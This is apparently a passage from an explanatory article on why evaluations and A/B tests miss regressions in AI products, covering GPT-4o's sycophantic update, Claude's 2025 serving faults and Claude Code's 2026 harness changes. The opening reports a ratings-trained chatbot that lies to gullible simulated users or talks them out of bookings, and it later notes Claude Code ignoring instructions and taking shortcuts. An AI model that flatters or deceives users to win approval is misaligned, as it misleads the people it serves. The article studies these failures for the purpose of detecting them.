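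This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In an A/B test, approval would presumably have stayed about the same among 98% of users and risen among the other 2%, for a slight overall gain. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

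Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the susceptible users came with descriptions that hinted at their gullibility. Real users do not come with such descriptions, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may learn something similar about them.

Newer work suggests that ratings only partly explain sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* followed three families of open models through training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before any training on preferences, and that preference training often added little or none. Those training recipes did not include live ratings from a product like ChatGPT. Meta did have live data, but found it so noisy that it used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to select training examples. It described using them in reinforcement learning as an open research question. An A/B test can favor a sycophantic model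 wherever the sycophancy came from, so neither finding makes approval a better measure of quality.

### Remedies from older products

Search engines and social networks have dealt with misleading short tests for years. At Google, showing more ads may raise revenue in a short test, but people who see too many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes measuring this effect by showing two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from habits the users picked up earlier. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

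A chatbot company could copy this design by giving one group of users a more flattering model and another group a less flattering one for three months. It would then switch both groups to the same model and could compare how they respond when the model's answers contradict them.

A simpler method is the *long-run holdout*, in which a small group of users goes without a change for months or years. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and passed the comparison group's within three months.

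Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that short and long tests usually point in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But changes to content quality were one of the main exceptions, and a change in how honestly a chatbot answers looks more like a change in content quality than a new page layout. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may have a similar problem.

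Holdouts are also awkward for a product that changes so quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, so a three-month test could outlast the model it was testing. The company could instead test a training method across several updates, but it would have to train and run two lines of models, for example one trained on user ratings and one trained without them.

*Guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse while the team tries to improve something else, are easier to adopt. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes A/B tests lasting 5 to 14 days in which the team chose its target metrics beforehand and also monitored guardrails. For a chatbot, the rate of sycophantic answers could be a guardrail, and OpenAI measured that rate in live tests of GPT-5.

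Guardrails protect only against problems somebody has thought of, and adding more makes false alarms more likely. If a company monitors 20 independent guardrails and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real declines harder to detect.

Kohavi and colleagues also recommend that a company agree on an *overall evaluation criterion*, a measure of success, before seeing results. This stops a team from claiming success based on whichever number happened to rise. Choosing the criterion is harder for chatbots than it was for Bing. Sessions per user would have exposed Bing's bug if frustrated searchers had started to leave, but in April 2025 more users were returning to ChatGPT every day with the flattering model, so a criterion based on return visits would have supported the launch.

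### What A/B tests do well

Expert opinion is still no substitute for A/B tests. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, though the teams that built them believed they were useful. People also overlook good ideas. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, describes a simple change to Bing that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Bing had delayed the change for months because nobody recognized its value.

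Live tests also cover far more of what people do with a product. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in a thousand. Ten testers who each have 20 conversations have only an 18% chance of encountering it, while a live test with 100,000 conversations will include about 100 cases. The company still has to count those cases, but random assignment makes the comparison between models fair whether it counts thumbs-up ratings, factual errors or flattery.

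Experienced experimenters also distrust results that look too good. The textbook recommends automatic alerts for implausibly large gains, which usually come from serious bugs, such as a system recording the same revenue twice. Meta's limit on reward-model win rates works on the same principle.

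## Claude's server faults of August and September 2025

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's checks because OpenAI had no score for flattery and users liked being flattered. In August and September, by contrast, three faults in the servers that run Claude made some answers worse in ways that users disliked and that ordinary benchmarks could in principle measure. But most requests still got normal answers, and Anthropic's evaluations did not show the damage.

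### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use Claude through Anthropic's products and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so a change that is harmless on one can cause errors on another.

The faults began on August 5, when the software that distributes requests among servers started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, for reasons Anthropic did not explain. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing began sending more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during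 one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected peaked at only 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as earlier ones. As a result, some users kept getting bad answers while others were unaffected. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16.

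On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. People who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters.

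Anthropic quickly acknowledged part of this problem. In a status notice quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025), it reported that a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending early on August 28. Those dates match those of the token corruption, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

A compiler error was the hardest of the faults to diagnose. To avoid nonsense, Claude picks its next token only from the most likely ones, usually those whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. The models are too large for a single chip, so the software must sort probabilities calculated on several chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, had converted some calculations from 16-bit to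 32-bit precision to make them faster. This could produce different results for the most likely token at different steps, and the token could then be missing from the list. Engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem (it gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date) and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper error in the approximate method that the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the error could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

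Anthropic confirmed the error in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. After user reports about Opus 3, it reversed the change for that model too on September 12. Anthropic had written on September 9, in its public incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), that a bug with nearly the same dates also affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

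### Why Anthropic was slow to find them

Users began complaining about Claude in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes posts ranging from detailed bug reports to general statements that Claude had become much worse. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting the model's performance, which the company denied. Others blamed the people complaining, saying their conversations or projects might have grown too long for the model to handle.

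Because of sticky routing, two people could use the same model on the same day and truthfully give opposite accounts of it. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

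Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might write a line containing a stray Thai character, get an error when it runs the program, and correct the line. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would count this as a success. If corrupted tokens appear in 10% of tasks and Claude recovers nine times out of ten, the score falls by at most 1 percentage point, while a user watching Claude work sees an error in one task out of ten.

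More broadly, the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the live service. Some outside engineers thought part of the problem called for unit tests, which automatically check that a small piece of code returns the right result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noted "the apparent absence of unit tests". Engineers could, for instance, give the approximate and exact methods the same probabilities and check that both find the same top token. Because the right answer is known, a single mismatch would reveal an error. However, the test would have caught the compiler error only if it included the batch sizes that triggered it, and it would not have caught the misrouted requests.

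### How averaging dilutes a fault

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were. Suppose that Claude normally succeeds at 70% of tasks and that a faulty server lowers the success rate by 20 points. The drop in the overall average is 20 points multiplied by the share of requests that the fault affects:

- at 0.8% of requests, 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points
- at 16% of requests, 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points

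A benchmark score is too imprecise to reveal the smaller drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance deviation from the true success rate. For questions with right and wrong answers,

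SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of questions. With a success rate of 70% and 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. The new version's score has a similar error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Even the 3.2-point drop in the worst hour would barely exceed that.

The formula for statistical power that applies to repeated runs also applies to questions. The variance σ² is now p(1 − p), or 0.21, and the number of questions needed to detect a drop of 0.16 points is

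n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.0016² ≈ 1.3 million

for each version, again with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a 3.2-point drop takes only about 3,200 questions per version, because a drop 20 times as large needs 400 times fewer questions.

Both figures apply only if the test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests. An evaluation run on separate servers would miss the misrouting no matter how many questions it included.

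When a user is stuck on a faulty server, the fault affects all of that person's requests, so their success rate falls by the full 20 points, from 70% to 50%. About 90 tasks before the change and 90 after it would be enough to detect this drop with the same power, and a programmer who uses Claude all day could easily do that many. The programmer can also see how each task went wrong, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't record.

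Sticky routing concentrates a fault on fewer users without changing the average success rate. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 800 of all those requests go to faulty servers, where the success rate is 20 points lower. If the software routes every request independently, about 55% of users reach a faulty server, most of them only once or twice. If routing is perfectly sticky, all of the faulty servers' requests come from eight users. The overall success rate falls by 0.16 points in both cases, but with sticky routing those eight users could reasonably call the model broken while nearly everyone else would disagree. A company could find the fault by comparing success rates across groups of servers, since the full 20-point drop would appear in one group.

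Asking the same questions repeatedly reduces the noise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

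Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so treating them as independent makes an evaluation look more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

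### Comparing answers question by question

Much of this noise disappears if both versions answer the same questions and the company compares their answers question by question. Some questions are harder than others for both versions, so the choice of questions affects both scores in similar ways. These comparisons remove that shared variation.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models using McNemar's 1947 test. The test ignores every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. Among the rest, it compares b, the number that only the old version got right, with c, the number that only the new version got right. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

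Suppose that the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 680, as follows:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 660 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 280 |

The two scores by themselves, 70% and 68%, give little reason to worry. The difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points when the scores are treated as independent, and chance alone would produce a drop of at least 2 points about 17% of the time.

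The individual answers give much stronger evidence. Of the 60 questions on which the versions disagree, 40 went from right to wrong. The chance of getting 40 or more heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.7%. McNemar's original formula gives

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 ≈ 6.7

which is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Kübler and colleagues use the exact coin-toss probability instead of this approximation, and they count only declines, which makes the test more sensitive to them.

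To try out the method, they ran several open models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They began with changes that should not affect quality. They reran the same command on Llama 3.1 8B, switched serving software, used one chip instead of eight, and used an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores still flipped between right and wrong, because tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks. The test did not flag any of these variants.

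The researchers also tested *quantized* models, whose numbers are stored less precisely to save memory and time. One quantized variant of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points. If the two versions were equally good, a result that extreme would occur about once in 60,000 tries. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.29 points under the same treatment, which the test also flagged. The evidence for this drop is much weaker, since chance would produce it 2.5% of the time and the study made 17 such comparisons.

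In the most extreme case, the larger model's score fell from 57% to 18%. The loss was much smaller with different serving software, which suggested that a bug in the original software had made the model look far less capable than it was, as a serving fault had done with Claude.

A fault may affect only one kind of task, so Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways. One test pools all the questions and works best when quality falls everywhere. Another uses the benchmark with the strongest evidence of decline, which helps when a fault mainly damages one skill, such as mathematics. The third uses Fisher's method, a standard way to combine evidence from separate experiments, and is a compromise between the other two. They flag a model if any of the tests gives a significant result, though this produces more false alarms.

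The researchers also found a way to test with fewer questions. Questions on which both versions always agree provide no evidence of decline. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with some randomness in its answers, and it always passed or always failed 5,604 of them. Removing these almost halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by one form of quantization and 89% of those from another.

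Pairing would have helped with Claude's faults, though how much depends on how often an unchanged model flips. The number of shared questions needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of scores that flip) / δ²

where δ is the drop to be detected. With the 1.3% of flips that Kübler and colleagues saw when they reran the same command, detecting a drop of 0.16 points takes about 40,000 questions instead of 1.3 million. But those runs always picked the most likely token. Chatbots and coding agents usually choose with some randomness, and if 20% of scores flip from run to run, the test needs about 610,000 questions. Pairing makes the 3.2-point drop practical to detect, but the original 0.8% fault remains very difficult to find from the overall average.

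### When answers flip but accuracy stays level

McNemar's test can also pass a model whose answers have changed considerably. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization usually left a model's accuracy within 2 points of the original while changing up to 13.6% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Many answers improved because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, with only a small gap between the probabilities of their two most likely options. A slight disturbance can therefore change a wrong answer more easily than a right one. In one quantized version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the wrong answers became right to offset most of the losses.

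Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so developers should count flips as well as measure accuracy. GPT-4 also judged that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversations. Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even when nothing meaningful has changed. In their tests, two quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same flip rate, about 9%, but only one had become less accurate.

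*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how many of a model's decisions change when nobody has changed the model. It tested two models that choose from fixed options, such as whether an AI agent should use a tool. Restarting one widely used serving program with identical settings changed between 0 and 22 of 2,400 decisions, while another program gave identical results every time. Quantization to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 decisions, and quantization to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. Counting changed decisions can therefore detect a real change to the model, provided the company has first measured how many decisions change without one.

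On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit model answered only six fewer correctly than the original. Its answers got worse on 436 questions and better on 430. McNemar's test would show no evidence of a decline, and on average there was hardly any. But a customer whose work depended on some of the 436 would have good reason to complain, and the improvements on other questions would not help them.

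The right measure depends on the purpose of the change. A high flip rate is little help in judging whether a newly trained model is better, because its answers are supposed to differ from the old model's. Changes to load balancing or token selection shouldn't affect the answers, so flips well above the usual level are a warning even if accuracy has not moved.

### Monitoring from outside

Customers can run their own checks, but ordinary benchmarks are an expensive and imprecise way to do so. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker, prompted by Anthropic's postmortem, that runs Claude Code on a set of software tasks every day. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model solves 70% of them, each day's score has a standard error of 6.5 points. Combining a week of results reduces this to about 2.4 points, but a sudden fault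 may then take days to show.

A cheaper approach is to look for any change in the model, without checking whether its answers are correct. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They requested one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods.

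In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions. On the live services, the researchers found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two did not reply and the other two would not give details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real or whether any made the models worse.

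Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a way to detect changes in a model from its ordinary output alone, without log probabilities. Only 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, supplied log probabilities. The method searches for short prompts to which a model gives different first tokens on different tries, even with randomness turned off. The leading tokens are then nearly tied, so a very small change to the model can break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public announcement that it had replaced the model.

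The paper cites Claude's faults as a reason for such monitoring, but these methods are better at finding changes that affect every request. When the misrouting began, it affected one Sonnet 4 request in 125. Even without sticky routing, 24 hourly checks would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once in a day, and one unusual reply among 24 would be easy to dismiss. A check of the first token could also miss a stray Thai word halfway through an answer.

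## Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs code on a programmer's computer, had become worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who found that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The servers that run Claude, which had caused the faults of 2025, were working normally, and nobody had altered the models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).

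| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These dates help explain why the complaints were inconsistent. In early April, someone who returned to an old session had both lower effort and missing reasoning, while someone who had switched back to high effort and always started new sessions had neither. From April 10 to 16, none of the three changes was in effect. Then Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and the length limit on the same day, so anyone who upgraded got a new model and new instructions at once. Anthropic had started looking into the complaints in early March but did not publish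 its explanation until April 23.

### The cut in reasoning effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then reported that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic therefore lowered the default to medium, accepting a slight loss of intelligence. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users.

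A small drop in the average score can mean a large drop for people who do difficult work. Suppose nine out of ten tasks in a test set are routine, and Claude solves 95% of them at either effort setting. On the other tenth, which are hard, lower effort cuts its success rate from 60% to 45%. The overall score would fall only from 91.5% to 90%, but a programmer who uses Claude only for hard tasks would see it fail 55% of the time instead of 40%. Anthropic did not publish its results by difficulty, so the real pattern is unknown.

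The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she had analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude had previously read several files before changing anything, but now it tended to start editing sooner and needed more correction.

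Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped storing the model's visible thinking in those files, which had probably misled Laurenzo about how much it was thinking. His objection to her estimates of thinking depth is reasonable, but it does not explain why Claude was reading less before it edited. The shift began in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort, so that change cannot be the whole explanation. On February 9, Anthropic had also begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, which may have contributed.

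Anthropic had announced the lower default in a dialog box and let users switch back. Most stayed on medium, even after the company added startup notices and a more visible selector, but this was weak evidence that they preferred medium. One programmer told Cherny that he had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 because users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

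Lower effort also saved Anthropic computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports widespread speculation that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for the decline. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said it never degrades its models on purpose. The company could have sincerely believed that lowering effort was good for users and also had a financial reason to favor it.

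### How Claude lost its reasoning

A language model does not remember earlier requests, so Claude Code sends the conversation so far with each new one, including the user's messages, Claude's edits and commands, and their results. It normally also includes the reasoning Claude wrote before each step. Anthropic's developer guide *Context editing* explains that Opus models since 4.5 and Sonnet models since 4.6 keep all earlier reasoning by default, while older versions keep only the reasoning from the last turn.

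Reprocessing a long conversation with every message would be expensive, so Anthropic's servers cache the work they have already done. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again at the next message. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which one message after a break could use a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic tried advising people to clear old conversations, then experimented with automatically removing old messages, tool results or reasoning. Cherny said that removing the reasoning "performed the best".

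Anthropic released that change on March 26. Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour, and then resume sending the full history. But the instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning stayed in effect for the rest of the session.

A programmer might ask Claude why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. Claude considers adding a delay, realizes this would only hide the error, and starts changing how the shop saves orders. When the programmer returns from lunch, Claude can still see its edits, but no longer the reasoning that ruled out the delay. Anthropic had accepted this loss as part of the design.

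Claude then reads two more files and concludes that it must not change one of them. A few steps later, the fault removes that conclusion too. Claude may now reread the files, edit the one it had decided to leave alone, or go back to the idea of a delay. It can see what it did but not why, so it seems forgetful and repetitive to the programmer. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, the message counts as a new turn, and Claude loses even its reasoning about the work in progress.

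The change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session, but the fault made every later request in these sessions require more computation. A cache can be reused only up to the point where a new request differs from the previous one. Removing a block of reasoning creates such a difference, so the servers repeatedly had to reprocess whatever came after it. Anthropic believes this is why some users separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

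### Why the checks missed the fault

The bug involved the API, the model's extended thinking and Claude Code's handling of conversation history, so a reviewer who looked at only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code from all the necessary repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic has not published its unit tests or end-to-end tests, but the fault suggests how they could have passed. Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning on the first request after a break, so that request was the same with or without the fault. A unit test that checked whether the reasoning had been dropped at that point would pass. An end-to-end test that gave Claude a task in a new session and checked the finished code would also pass. To expose the fault, a test had to simulate an hour's break, send at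 least two requests and examine the reasoning included with the second.

Employees missed the fault partly because many of them were using a different build. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the problem hard to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tried public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Even employees with the public build can miss a regression if their server settings or working habits differ from customers'.

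Many customers used old sessions heavily. Anthropic described a session left idle for more than an hour as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones. Several people on Hacker News worked the same way, and 6keZbCECT2uB objected even to the intended design because they had expected to resume work after hours or days with the full context. People who discuss postmortems online are probably heavier users than most, but counting sessions can still make this kind of use look rarer than it is, because a session that someone returns to all week counts only once.

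### A harmful line in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on the evaluations they had chosen, so Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

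Engineers who were investigating the earlier complaints then tested the prompt by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to see what difference it makes. For line i of a prompt P, the effect is

effect of line i = score with P − score with P without line i

The engineers used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one of them showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20, after four days. It might have stayed much longer if the company had not already been looking for the causes of other problems.

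Anthropic did not name the evaluation or disclose how many others it ran. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models is harder to explain that way. Some brevity instructions may have remained in the prompt after the reversal. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who reported finding them there and got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems, so the improvement could have had other causes.

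Removing one line at a time can also miss harm that comes from several lines together, and Anthropic found that the length limit had caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may look harmless. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. Removing each line of a 20-line prompt in turn takes only 20 tests, but testing every combination of lines would take 2²⁰, or more than a million.

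The choice of model also matters. Anthropic wrote the length limit to address a tendency of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### The same model with different settings

Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much worse Claude performed without its earlier reasoning. The closest one is for a different model, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, since the model had completed much longer video games.

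The benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, much like Claude in a resumed session. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again. OpenAI gave only the combined result, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

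OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model could do better than its official score. But ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found a large difference with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, with one that uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows scores on a semi-private set of games at four of the six effort settings.

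| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Lowering the effort from high to medium reduced the score by 16.2 points in the standard harness but only 1.5 points with OpenAI's features. The second drop is smaller partly because the scores in the right-hand column are so close to 100% that they have little room to vary. Even so, the effect of lower effort in one harness may be a poor guide to its effect in another. Anthropic had tested medium effort before the reasoning fault existed, so those tests could not measure how the two problems together would affect users.

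*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five other metrics after publishing these results. The title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, although on a different set of games, so the newer model must have contributed a good deal of the improvement.

ARC Prize's standard harness serves the legitimate purpose of comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as long as they are available to all API users and testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of results separately. For a company checking an update, results obtained with the settings its customers will have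 are more useful.

Discarding a model's earlier reasoning harms some tasks much more than others. The AI developer MiniMax (2025) compared its M2 model with and without reasoning from earlier turns. Without it, the score fell from 69.4 to 67.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and from 87 to 64 on Tau², which tests tool use over a long conversation. The coding loss is no larger than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs of coding agents. If Claude responded similarly, an ordinary coding benchmark could have missed the fault even with the reasoning removed, while people in long sessions would have noticed it easily.

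Research on harnesses in general has found less dramatic effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses across seven models on a set of hard tasks and found no average difference between any two harnesses, though each was the best for at least one model.

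These results are compatible if a harness helps some models and hinders others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model and harness, and *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, both found that the harness's effect depended on the model and the task. A score therefore describes one combination of model, harness, settings and session history. Changing any of these can make the product worse, even though the score remains accurate for the old combination.

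Testing every combination is unrealistic because harnesses change often. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular ones ship more than two releases a day. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between the fix for the reasoning fault and the removal of the length limit. Detecting a one-point change on a 500-task benchmark takes 36 runs per version, so testing two releases a day would require 36,000 task attempts a day for each model, all in new sessions.

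## The spread of goblin metaphors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Anthropic could have caught the fault in Claude Code's old sessions by testing one, but even a test under the right conditions misses a change that nobody thought to measure. Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, but no evaluation score dropped and no training metric spiked.

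### From the first complaints to GPT-5.4

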